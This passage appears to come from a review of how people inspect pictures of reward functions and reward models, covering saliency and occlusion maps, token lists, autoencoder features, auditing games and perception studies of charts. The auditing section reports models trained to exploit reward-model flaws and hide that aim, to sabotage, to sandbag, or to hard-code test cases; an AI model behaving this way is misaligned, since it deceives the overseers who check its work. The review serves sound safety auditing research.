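The shortcut also did little damage in a second environment, which had goals in both corners. There the network gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative values otherwise. These values were wrong, but reaching a goal still scored higher than anything else. Policies trained on them earned almost the same true reward as policies trained on the correct function.

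Michaud and colleagues also describe an environment where the shortcut would fail. If touching some object made all the goal blocks vanish, the network would reward the agent for touching it, but the agent would earn no true reward. So whether this reward model is misspecified depends on where someone uses it, and the maps don't show that.

### The score display in Seaquest

Michaud and colleagues then trained reward models for two Atari games: Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and Seaquest, a submarine game. The reward was 1 when the player scored a point and 0 otherwise. Occlusion maps showed that the Breakout model depended mostly on the ball, which makes sense because the player is about to score when the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them. The Seaquest model depended most consistently on the score display.

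Seaquest updates its on-screen score on the same step as the reward, so a network can predict the reward by checking whether those pixels have changed, without reading the digits. Breakout updates its score one step later, too late to help predict the reward. When the researchers removed the score display from both games, the Breakout model's outputs stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became much noisier, confirming what the maps had indicated about which model relied on the display.

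They were less useful for predicting how well an agent would play. Michaud and colleagues trained policies on the true and learned rewards, with and without the score on screen, and measured the true return.

| Game | Return after training on the true reward | Return after training on the learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
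| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The Seaquest model could still train a better-than-random policy after losing its main feature, as Michaud and colleagues emphasise, but all the learned rewards fell well short of the real one. The Breakout model, whose map looked sound, did worse on this measure than the Seaquest model, whose map looked suspicious. A comparison between two different games is weak evidence, but a reviewer who approved the Breakout model and rejected the Seaquest one would have picked the worse reward for training.

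Michaud and colleagues say this problem arises because attribution methods treat all changes in output as equally important. A harmless rescaling of all the rewards therefore counts as an enormous change, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the outputs but sends the agent to the wrong place. They call their methods conservative because the maps highlight major differences along with many irrelevant ones. They also warn that the methods are not guaranteed to reveal a fault and so could create a false sense of security. Several other attribution methods they tried, including Integrated Gradients, performed poorly on these reward models.

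### Stories about saliency maps

The hand-made inputs were an unusual step. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how other researchers had interpreted saliency maps of game-playing agents. These maps depict policies, not reward functions, but the viewer has a similar task. Of 90 papers, 11 used such maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of what it had learned. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

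Some of the claims were hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could show that an agent had not "misunderstood" something.

Untested claims may still be true, so Atrey and colleagues tested three hypotheses of their own. They used versions of Atari games that let them edit the underlying state, for example by moving a wall of bricks, and the game then redrew the screen. The resulting image looks normal, whereas blurring or masking pixels may produce an image unlike any the network was trained on.

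The first hypothesis concerned a well-known Breakout strategy of digging a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can reach the top layers. A saliency map was bright around a tunnel, suggesting that the agent had learned to aim at it. To test this, Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright, but it faded when the bricks moved left and intensified when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness apparently depended on where the tunnel was, so the map was poor evidence that the agent aimed at tunnels in general.

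The second involved Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character. Perhaps the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died earlier, but the score's brightness changed over time in almost the same way as in the unaltered game. Across the four changes, the correlation between the effect on reward and the effect on brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. The map correctly suggested that the score influenced the agent, but it didn't show which changes would reduce its reward most.

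The third hypothesis came from the Amidar maps, where enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player. That would suggest that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. But when the researchers measured distance and brightness over 1,000 frames, they found only weak correlations, positive for some of the five enemies and negative for others. When they then moved the enemies closer and further away, the correlations were all between −0.06 and 0.04, so the pattern they thought they had seen was not there.

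This last case is the most worrying for visual inspection, because specialists misread the maps even though they were already sceptical of them. Still, we can't infer from three hypotheses about two games how many of the 46 published claims are wrong. Atrey and colleagues selected patterns that were atypical, interesting or popular, which may be more likely than most to mislead. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining.

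Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also worry that people make up explanations after the fact, so they replace the overlay with numbers. They add up the importance of each object's pixels, such as those of the ball or the paddle, average the totals over a fixed set of images, and track the averages during training. Because the images stay the same, any change in the averages must come from the network. This avoids much of the problem Clark and colleagues found with eye-catching watermarks, but someone must first list the objects to measure, and a fault involving anything else could go unnoticed.

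### Word lists from language reward models

The reward models behind chatbots take text as input, so researchers have had to find other things to display. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the completeness of a gridworld heatmap. The researchers used ten publicly available reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or a piece of computer code. The models' vocabularies contained roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. The researchers sorted the answers by score and read the top and bottom of each list.

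The lists made it easy to see that some models gave very low scores to the names of social groups. One model ranked "homosexuals" second from the bottom of its vocabulary, just below "jihadists". Another placed "blacks" near the bottom, among slurs and words for violent crimes. Christian and colleagues suggest that the training data mentions these groups disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected answers, so the models learned to penalise the words themselves. If so, the group names are spurious features. Nine of the ten models came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a leading benchmark for reward models.

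The lists also varied a lot between models. Two models from the same developer ranked different values highly, with "love" and "wonder" near the top of one list and "freedom" and "opportunity" near the top of the other. The bottom of the first list was mostly words for harm and abuse, and the bottom of the second was mostly fragments of code.

A reader of a sorted list would be unlikely to notice two patterns that Christian and colleagues found. Using regression, they showed that most of the models gave higher scores to more common words, which a reward model should not do. After they accounted for how positive or negative each word was, the effect was still statistically clear in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question and in eight for the question about the worst thing ever. The models were also, on average, more sensitive to differences among positive words when asked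 about the best thing and among negative words when asked about the worst.

The method's main limitation is that it covers only very short answers. Faults such as a preference for long explanations can't appear in a list of single tokens, although Christian and colleagues used an automated search to extend some of their findings to longer sequences.

### Features and layers

Another approach is to display what happens inside the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model around a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a language model's internal state into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. The reward is then

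r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

where zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is its fixed weight. A feature with a positive weight raises the reward, and a feature with a negative weight lowers it.

The reviewer sees a card for each feature, with its weight, a short description and some passages that activate it. Another language model, GPT-4o, writes the descriptions because there are too many features for people to interpret by hand. The examples that Zhang and colleagues present look reassuring, with positive weights on features for calculations and ethical considerations and negative weights on features for offensive language and harmful advice.

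The passages sometimes fit their descriptions poorly. One of the three passages for "ethical considerations" is a stock closing line inviting the user to ask further questions, and one of those for "derogatory and offensive" is a mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar. The "ethical considerations" feature may partly reward polite boilerplate, which a reviewer who read only the label would not suspect. Three passages are too few to confirm this, but they show that the reviewer is relying on GPT-4o's judgement as well as their own.

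Zhang and colleagues tested whether the features affect the reward by changing the weight of one associated with safety. Scores for safe answers to safety-related questions rose clearly, while other scores hardly moved. The researchers measured this kind of control and the model's overall accuracy, but not whether someone reading the cards could find a fault.

*SteerRM* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to correct a known formatting bias in a reward model. It generates pairs of answers that differ in format or style, finds the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them when the reward model is in use. This requires no visual inspection, but a developer has to suspect the bias first.

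The software described in *reward-lens* produces charts of a reward model's layers. In the models it covers, the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final internal state, and that state is itself a sum of contributions from every component. The total can therefore be split exactly:

reward = w·h₀ + w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + b

Here h₀ is the initial representation of the text, each c is what one component adds, w is the set of weights, and b is a constant. One chart plots the running score after each layer, and another ranks the components by the size of their contributions.

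The paper applies both charts to two widely used reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of better and worse answers. In Skywork, the gap between the two answers typically reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it did so earlier, between 64% and 78% of the way through on average. In both models, one component of the last layer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs.

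A direct test did not support the conclusion a reviewer would naturally draw from the chart, that the last layers matter most. The test copies a component's activity from the worse answer into the processing of the better one and measures how much the reward changes. In one Skywork example, altering the late components with the largest contributions had almost no effect, while altering the first layer had the largest effect. Across three examples for each model, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. *reward-lens* attributes this to redundancy, since other parts of the network can compensate for a change to a late layer but not for damage to an early one. Six examples is a small sample, but the results are a good reason not to assume that the components with the largest contributions in the chart have the largest causal effect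 on the reward.

Even a perfectly accurate chart of this type would show where in the network a preference forms, not whether it is good. To look for faults, the software compares the scores of answers that differ in length, confidence, formatting and other qualities. Skywork scored confident and heavily formatted answers lower, and ArmoRM scored them higher. But these results come from two pairs of answers for each quality, and the paper calls them directional.

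### From case reports to auditing games

These case reports show that people can detect real faults in reward models from displays, but not how often people miss them, because nobody reports the faults they overlooked. Researchers who published five successful inspections could have inspected five faulty models or five hundred. They are also more likely to publish a surprising fault than a map in which nothing stood out, which makes the failure rate even harder to estimate.

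In an auditing game, one group plants a fault and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In the best-known game, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, blinded teams investigated a language model trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of reward-model biases involved at 52 and notes that not every team succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours. The teams studied the chatbot's behaviour as well as its inner workings, and their inspection was far more thorough than a reviewer's glance at a heatmap.

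Kocher and colleagues run the original and retrained versions of a language model on ordinary text and list the words that the retrained version is more likely to produce. When they applied this method to models with planted biases, the lists contained words related to roughly a third of the biases. A reader with only the lists would have little chance of finding the rest.

Human teams are hard to recruit and can play each game only once, so later researchers have mostly replaced them with AI systems. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI agents play the Marks game. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 language models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per attempt and succeeded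 if any was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts for the model under investigation, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, the technique that *reward-lens* adapted for its layer charts, provided little benefit overall but helped in some cases. For one model that was quietly hostile to AI regulation, sparse autoencoder features raised successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16.

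Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often had the relevant evidence but didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder displayed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. This resembles the decision errors in X-ray reading. People might well do better than a small AI model here, or they might do worse because they have less patience for long lists of features.

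Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow retraining changes a small, readable part of a network, whereas faults from ordinary training may be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether a tool's success on implanted behaviours extends to natural ones.

Most of these games include only faulty models, so they can't measure false alarms. Two audits that included sound models had opposite results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two sound ones. The three models had not been trained to hide the sabotage. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues,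 2025), a team looking for models that deliberately underperformed initially classified only one model in five correctly and flagged all three sound ones.

Each audit covered only five models, too few to estimate hit or false alarm rates precisely. A reviewer with a 50% chance of detecting each saboteur would still catch all three one time in eight, and one with a 50% chance of wrongly flagging each sound model would clear both one time in four. Both audits also examined the behaviour of language models, and the auditors could question the models or run tests on them, which a reviewer with only a picture of a reward function cannot do.

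## Experiments on how people read colours, bars and curves

A reviewer can misjudge an accurate picture of a reward function by misreading its colours, bars or curves. The experiments on such errors used general charts and attribution maps of image classifiers, and in most of them people read values rather than looked for faults. Applying the results to pictures of reward functions is therefore an inference. The results suggest which displays would lead reviewers to miss faults or report false ones, but not how often this would happen.

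### Which marks people read most accurately

Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, listed ten basic judgements that people make when they read a chart and ranked them by expected accuracy. Position along a common scale comes first, followed by position along matching scales that are not lined up. Length, direction and angle share third place. Area is fourth, volume and curvature share fifth, and shading and colour saturation come last.

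They then tested part of the ranking. In one experiment, 51 people looked at 50 bar charts, each with two bars or segments marked with dots. They said which was smaller and estimated, at a glance, what percentage it was of the larger. People could compare the positions of the tops when the two shared a baseline, but had to compare lengths when they were segments stacked at different heights. The typical error, converted from the researchers' logarithmic scale, was about 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for position and 5 to 6.5 for length. Errors of more than about 16 points were five times as common for length as for position. In a second experiment, errors for angles in a pie chart were about twice as large as errors for positions in a bar chart. People with technical jobs did no better than people without technical experience, so expertise probably wouldn't protect a reviewer from such mistakes.

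Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the bar chart experiment with paid online workers, 50 for each chart. People again judged position more accurately than length, although their length judgements were more accurate than in the original. Heer and Bostock added circles and rectangles, and found that people judged areas less accurately than angles. *An experiment in graphical perception* reports a similar ranking and adds that accuracy depends on the distance between the two objects being compared. This could matter on a large heatmap, where a reviewer may need to compare squares in opposite corners.

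People rarely misjudged which of two values was smaller. They did so four times in Cleveland and McGill's bar chart experiment and in 14 of 3,481 answers in Heer and Bostock's. But the smaller value in Cleveland and McGill's experiment was never more than 83% of the larger, and an agent will choose the better of two actions even if the difference is tiny.

Neither experiment tested colour, which Cleveland and McGill ranked last on the basis of theory and earlier work. The closest thing to a reward heatmap in their paper is a US map with each state shaded by its murder rate. They proposed replacing such shading with a small bar inside a frame. The frame helps because how easily people notice a difference depends on its size relative to the things being compared (Weber's law). Bars of height 90 and 93 differ by about 3%, but in frames of height 100 the empty spaces above them are 10 and 7,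 which differ by 30%.

A framed bar could show one reward per square of a gridworld, but Jenner and Gleave's maps show five. Colour can also alert viewers to outliers, as *Susceptibility of domain experts to color manipulation* notes. A sensible compromise would be to use colour to help reviewers find suspicious squares and to print the exact reward when they point at one. This would prevent misreadings of the squares they check, but they could still misread the others.

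### Colour scales that hide or invent differences

A rainbow scale runs through the colours of the spectrum, for example from blue through green and yellow to red. People reliably sort grey paint chips from dark to light, but they put red, green, yellow and blue chips in various orders, so a rainbow scale doesn't intuitively show them which values are higher. The hues also change unevenly along the scale. Shades within the green section look alike, which hides real differences in the data, while abrupt changes between hues look like edges in the data.

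Suppose a reward rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the squares leading to a goal. On a rainbow colour map, a bright yellow band might cross the path, and a reviewer could mistake it for an abrupt change in the reward. The reviewer could also miss a real step between two green squares.

*The misuse of colour in science communication* (Crameri, Shephard and Heron, 2020) recommends colour maps without these uneven gradients and warns that people with colour-vision deficiencies may be unable to read red–green maps. This is a serious problem for reward heatmaps, because green for reward and red for punishment is an obvious choice, and a reviewer who confuses the two could miss a reward with the wrong sign. Blue and red are safer. Software has also improved, and Eddins's *Rainbow Color Map Critiques* gives the background to MathWorks' decision to change MATLAB's default colour map.

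Reviewers who drop the rainbow colour scale still have to choose a replacement. *Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures* shows the same striped pattern in three colour scales. The finest stripes are hard to see in the rainbow and in a diverging scale, which runs from one colour through a neutral midpoint to another. They are easier to see in a sequential scale, which runs from light to dark. But a reward heatmap needs something like a diverging scale to separate reward from punishment. *True colours or red herrings?*, which compared colour maps for plots of mechanical stress in models of fossils, found the rainbow unsuitable but found no replacement that was best in every case. It suggests using different maps for different types of data, or providing a second set of plots. A reviewer could likewise use one heatmap for the sign of each reward and another for its size.

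*Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad* (2024) argues that designers can build rainbow scales without the uneven hues and place particular hues on key values, like marks on a ruler. If every ordinary step should receive a reward of −0.01, for example, a distinctive hue at that value would make any exception easy to spot. This seems useful when the reviewer knows the intended value, which is more likely for a hand-written reward function than for a learned one.

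Surrounding colours can mislead reviewers even on a good colour scale. A medium grey square looks lighter among dark squares than among light ones, and the resulting errors can reach about 20% of the scale, or 0.4 on a heatmap running from −1 to 1. Two squares with the same reward could look different if one is next to the goal and the other next to a hazard, which might cause a false alarm. Two squares with different rewards could also look the same, which might cause a miss. Varying hue along with lightness reduces the effect, and neutral borders between squares may also help.

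### One extreme reward

On a linear colour scale, a single extreme reward can leave few shades to distinguish the others. If one transition earns 100 and the scale runs from 0 to 100, rewards of 1 and 3 differ by 2% of the range, or about five shades out of 256. Few reviewers would notice this difference, but if the agent can collect the extra 2 on every step, the total can exceed the single reward of 100.

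Designers can cap the scale, so that everything above a limit gets the same colour, or make it logarithmic. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) describes capping as a way to remove outlying values from attribution maps. The table below shows how far along the scale each reward would fall.

| Colour scale | Reward of 1 | Reward of 3 | Reward of 10 | Reward of 100 |
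|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0 to 100 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 100% |
| Linear, capped at 10 | 10% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Logarithmic, 1 to 100 | 0% | 24% | 50% | 100% |

Capping the colour scale or making it logarithmic makes small rewards easier to tell apart. However, a capped scale gives 10 and 100 the same colour, so a reviewer could miss an absurdly large reward unless the software marks the capped squares. An ordinary logarithmic scale cannot show zero or negative rewards, and it makes 100 look only twice as large as 10. Showing two linear maps, one capped and one covering the full range, would avoid most of these problems.

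The opposite mistake is to exaggerate small differences. If software rescales every attribution map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour, a model that barely responds to a watermark can produce the same bright patch as one that depends on it heavily, which would cause false alarms. Using the same scale for all models would prevent these, provided that the importance scores are in comparable units.

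### Reward bars

Reward bars should be relatively easy to read if they all start from the same line. Anderson and colleagues placed the six bars for each action side by side. If they had stacked them into a single column, viewers would have had to compare most of the components by length, with larger errors in both directions.

Truncated axes mainly cause false alarms. With an axis that starts at 95, rewards of 96 and 98 appear as bars of height 1 and 3, so the second looks three times as large when the real difference is about 2%. Starting the bars at zero removes the distortion. Starting at zero matters less for a line chart, because the viewer reads positions instead of lengths, and a narrower range may reveal a real change that a full axis would hide.

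Bars that show averages can also bias how people judge the underlying data. Newman and Scholl (2012) found that people judged values inside such a bar more likely to belong to the data than values equally far from the average but outside it. If a bar shows a reward's average over many steps, a reviewer may therefore underestimate how often the reward exceeds the average and miss occasional large rewards. Drawing the individual rewards as dots would show them directly. This bias is not a concern for the bars in Shi and colleagues' tool, because they show the reward at one moment, not an average.

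### Reward over time

A reward-over-time plot shows each reward by its position, which people read more accurately than any other visual cue. Comparing two curves is harder because viewers have to judge the gap between them as a length. Cleveland and McGill discuss an example, a chart of England's trade with the East Indies in which the gap between the import and export curves represents the trade imbalance. Someone comparing two reward models on the same run would have the same difficulty and might miss a disagreement or imagine one. Plotting the difference as a separate curve would let them judge it by position instead.

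Slopes are also harder to read than positions, and stretching a plot sideways makes them look flatter. A reviewer might therefore miss a gradual rise in reward that would be obvious on a narrower plot. Reviewers are also likely to miss a steady small reward, but a plot of the running total would show it as a rising line.

Noise complicates the search for outliers, and Jenner and Gleave's curves from learned rewards for mountain car were noisy. Suppose the errors in a sound reward model are independent and normally distributed. About 0.27% of them will be more than three standard deviations from the mean. A run of 1,000 steps will contain two or three such points on average, and about 93% of runs will contain at least one. A reviewer who treats every such point as suspicious will therefore flag almost every sound model.

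Smoothing reduces these false alarms but can cause misses. Averaging over 25 steps makes independent noise five times smaller, but it also shrinks a one-step reward of 10 to 0.4. That spike could be the exploitable flaw the reviewer is looking for. Showing the raw curve behind the smoothed one would keep the spike visible. These figures are calculations, not results from experiments with viewers, and the fivefold reduction assumes independent noise, while a reward model's errors are often correlated from one step to the next.

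### Attribution maps over photographs

Zhao and colleagues tested how the display changes people's reading of an attribution map. They divided 90 people equally among three displays: a heatmap, a set of contour lines, and a mask that showed only the areas above a threshold. In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of one map, with different thresholds or colour ranges, and selected those that faithfully captured a particular object. The researchers outlined the object in advance and didn't ask what the model would do, which limited the influence of people's expectations about the model.

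Participants were more tolerant of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. On average, they accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the map extended past the object's edges, but only 2.41 when it covered part of the object. If reviewers of reward models behave similarly, they may miss a spurious feature next to the right object, because the bright area includes both. They may also wrongly flag a sound model that recognises a dog by its head alone.

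Participants tolerated more excess in heatmaps (3.90 versions accepted) and contours (4.24) than in masks (2.63). They seemed to discount the fainter areas of a heatmap, which a mask can't distinguish from the brightest ones. A mask might therefore reduce misses, but it also makes the verdict depend heavily on the threshold. Participants accepted fewer scattered maps than compact ones, so a compact map may have an advantage whether or not the model is sound. They also accepted some versions of a map and rejected others that differed only in display settings, so a reviewer who sees a single version is partly relying on the designer's choice of settings.

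Laying a semi-transparent map over the photograph may cause further errors. At 50% opacity, the display averages the brightness of the two layers, so a map patch with brightness 0.6 appears as 0.4 over a dark area (0.2) and as 0.7 over a light area (0.8). Equally important areas then look unequal, which could hide a spurious feature in a shadow or exaggerate one in the sky. Placing the map beside the photograph, as Zhao and colleagues did, removes this effect but makes it harder to match locations.

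Other researchers have changed how the computer produces the map. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, studied models that match images with text, for which software can draw a map for any word. These models represent each word as a list of numbers, and related words have similar lists. If the similarity between "cat" and "dog" is 0.6, then for many attribution methods

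map for "cat" = 0.6 × map for "dog" + remainder

so the map for "cat" can light up a dog in a photograph with no cat. Across the names of 1,000 image categories, the average similarity was 0.59. The researchers' correction removes whatever the word shares with a list of rival words before the software draws the map.

They tested the correction with 200 people and 50 photographs, each containing at least two types of object. Each participant saw 31 heatmaps, including one to check that they were paying attention, and chose which of two objects in the photograph the model was focusing on, or neither. Some heatmaps were for an object that wasn't in the photograph. The correction clearly improved accuracy, confidence and trust. The reported statistics imply that it explained about 7% of the variation in accuracy that other factors did not, while the choice among five attribution methods explained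 about 15%.

The rival words in this study were the two objects in the photograph and the absent one, so the correction already accounted for the possible answers. General lists of category names also improved the maps in automated tests, but a developer looking for an unknown fault may not know which rivals to include. The result is most relevant to reward functions that score camera images against a written goal. There, a misplaced highlight could make the model seem to confuse two objects, causing a false alarm, or seem to recognise an object that it doesn't, causing a miss.

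Smoother saliency maps may also look more convincing without helping anyone find faults. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combined adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small input changes designed to fool it, with a blurring filter inside the network. The 65 participants in their study rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. But the method changes the network as well as the maps. On one set of photographs, accuracy fell from 96.3% with ordinary training to 66.6%, mostly because of the adversarial training. If smoother maps also raise reviewers' trust in faulty reward models, reviewers will miss more faults.

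In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) found that blur, colour shifts and changes in lighting distort attribution maps. In one blurred photograph, a network correctly recognised a fish, but its map highlighted a man instead. Such maps can make users reject correct predictions, so the researchers trained networks to produce the map that a clear image would have given. In their user studies, this improved task performance and made the maps seem more truthful and helpful. The distorted map may still be more useful for finding faults. The researchers acknowledge that it shows which parts of the blurred image influenced the network's prediction, so a reviewer who saw only the corrected map could miss a reward model that relies on the wrong object whenever the camera is out of focus.

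## Experiments on expectation and confirmation

Reviewers can read every colour, bar and curve correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion because of what they already believe. They may see the pattern they expect, stop looking once they have a plausible reading, or assume that the model relies on the same cues they would use. The experiments on these effects used scatterplots, simple charts and attribution maps of image classifiers, so applying their results to reward functions is again an inference.

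### Seeing the expected pattern

Xiong, Stokes and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?*, tested whether beliefs change how people judge a correlation. Participants estimated the correlations in four scatterplots with true values of 0.4 or 0.6 and axes labelled only X and Y. After an unrelated task, they saw the same plots with real labels, such as gun ownership and violent crime, or the number of lawyers and annual rainfall. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they believed each pair was related.

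People were quite accurate with the plain labels. Xiong and colleagues report that with the real labels, people's estimates moved towards their beliefs by about 0.1 in either direction. Their fitted slope implies a slightly smaller effect, about 0.024 per point of belief, or 0.14 from one end of the scale to the other. Disbelief may have mattered more than belief, because the largest change in an average estimate among the 295 participants was a drop from 0.40 to 0.29. A control group of 153 people saw letters both times, and their results ruled out delay and repetition as the cause. Experience with statistics or research made no clear difference.

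An error of 0.1 wouldn't hide an obvious fault, but it could change a borderline judgement, such as whether a learned reward rises as a robot approaches its goal. The experiment also doesn't show whether people saw a different correlation or saw the same one and reported it differently.

Beliefs probably matter more when a picture supports several readings. In *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026) chose nine scatterplots that five of ten pilot viewers had read mainly as a trend and the other five mainly as clusters. They then added labels and asked 60 people online and 10 in person to interpret the plots. People tended to report a trend when the labels suggested a strong causal link, as with study time and grades. They reported more varied patterns when the labels suggested no link, as with travel time to school and grades.

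Participants who saw a pattern that clashed with their beliefs often explained it away, for instance by suggesting there was too little data or an unseen factor. They also expressed more uncertainty. A reviewer who expects a reward model to be sound could similarly dismiss an odd patch on a heatmap as noise. Learned rewards are often noisy, so this explanation would often be correct, which makes real flaws harder to notice.

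Knowing what a picture contains also affects how people judge its clarity. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Visual Data Communication* (Xiong, van Weelden and Franconeri, 2019), students read a story about rival political parties and then looked at a graph of opinion polls. They predicted which features would stand out to someone who hadn't read the story. The researchers scored each feature from 0 to 5, with 5 for the one a student ranked first. Features from the story averaged 2.63 and the others 0.87, even though the students had been told to ignore the story.

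In that experiment, the students had also seen a version of the graph with the relevant features highlighted. Without the highlighting, the gap shrank to 2.48 against 1.79. Two further experiments, one with a bar chart, found the same bias, for a total of 85 students. The researchers never measured what uninformed viewers noticed, so we don't know how wrong the predictions were. Still, someone who knows where a fault is will probably overestimate how visible it is to a blinded reviewer, which is a good reason for researchers not to judge the readability of their own pictures.

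### Narrow questions and early stopping

A specific question can keep people from examining the rest of the data. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students invented data on the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. Plotting one against the other revealed a waving gorilla. One group was given three hypotheses to test and asked what else it could conclude. The other group was asked only what it concluded from the data.

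The odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times higher in the group without hypotheses. Yanai and Lercher describe these students as almost five times more likely to find it, but that treats odds as probabilities. If 40% of the hypothesis group had found it, for example, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that 76% of the other group did. The comparison involved only 33 students (p = 0.034), so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Students with hypotheses also often skipped plotting the data, which their questions didn't require, so the result partly reflects whether students made a plot at all rather than what they saw in it.

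*Jurassic Mark* (Boger, Most and Franconeri, 2021) showed every participant five series of seven scatterplots containing blue crosses, blue circles and green circles. In two of the series, the green circles in one plot formed a dinosaur. Some participants had to judge the arrangement of the blue crosses, while others watched for anything unusual. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had seen a dinosaur and whether they had seen a gorilla, which never appeared.

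| Task | Time per plot | Missed the dinosaur | Reported the dinosaur and also something that was never there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the blue crosses | 1 second | 14 of 15 | 1 |
| Judge the blue crosses | 2.5 seconds | 11 of 18 | 2 |
| Watch for anything unusual | 1 second | 5 of 20 | 1 |
| Watch for anything unusual | 2.5 seconds | 2 of 19 | 5 |

The open instruction helped a lot, but the last column suggests that some people who reported the dinosaur were inclined to say yes anyway. If we count the five doubtful reports in the last row as misses, the hit rate there falls from 89% to 63%, which is still well above the rate for people who were judging the crosses. A reviewer busy checking whether the goal square has the right colour could similarly miss a strange pattern elsewhere on the map.

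People may also stop looking because they are satisfied with what they have found. *Sensible AI* (2022) draws on the organisational theorist Karl Weick to argue that people who have a plausible explanation tend not to search for the accurate one. In its example, a radiologist checks a saliency map for a prediction of COVID-19, sees highlights inside the lungs and accepts the prediction. The highlights are in a reasonable place, but the radiologist still doesn't know what the model found there.

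*Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph* (Boger and Franconeri, 2024) provides some indirect evidence. Boger and Franconeri showed people bar charts with only four or six bars for 15 seconds and asked them to remember at least two interesting patterns. Each chart contained something improbable, such as a child who became shorter between the ages of 10 and 12. In the three planned comparisons, 46% to 58% of viewers missed the improbable pattern when the relevant bars were apart, and 13% to 32% missed it when they were adjacent.

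Boger and Franconeri attribute the misses to a limit on how many relationships people can process at once. Some viewers may also have stopped after finding two patterns, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Four bars form only six pairs, while even a small gridworld heatmap has far more pairs of cells.

### Expecting the model to reason like a person

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes a mathematical account of how people interpret saliency maps. In this account, people expect the AI to classify an image as they would before they see a map. They then compare the map with the one they would draw to justify each possible answer. The closer the match, the more they believe that the AI gave that answer.

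The theory expresses this as Bayes' rule. For an image x, a saliency map e and a possible answer c, the reader's belief that the AI chose c is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

P(c | x) is the prior, the reader's belief before seeing the map. The sum covers all the answers under consideration. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), depends on how similar the AI's map is to the one the reader would have drawn for c:

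p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]

Similarity is the cosine between the two maps, which is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. The only free parameter, λ, determines how quickly belief falls as similarity decreases.

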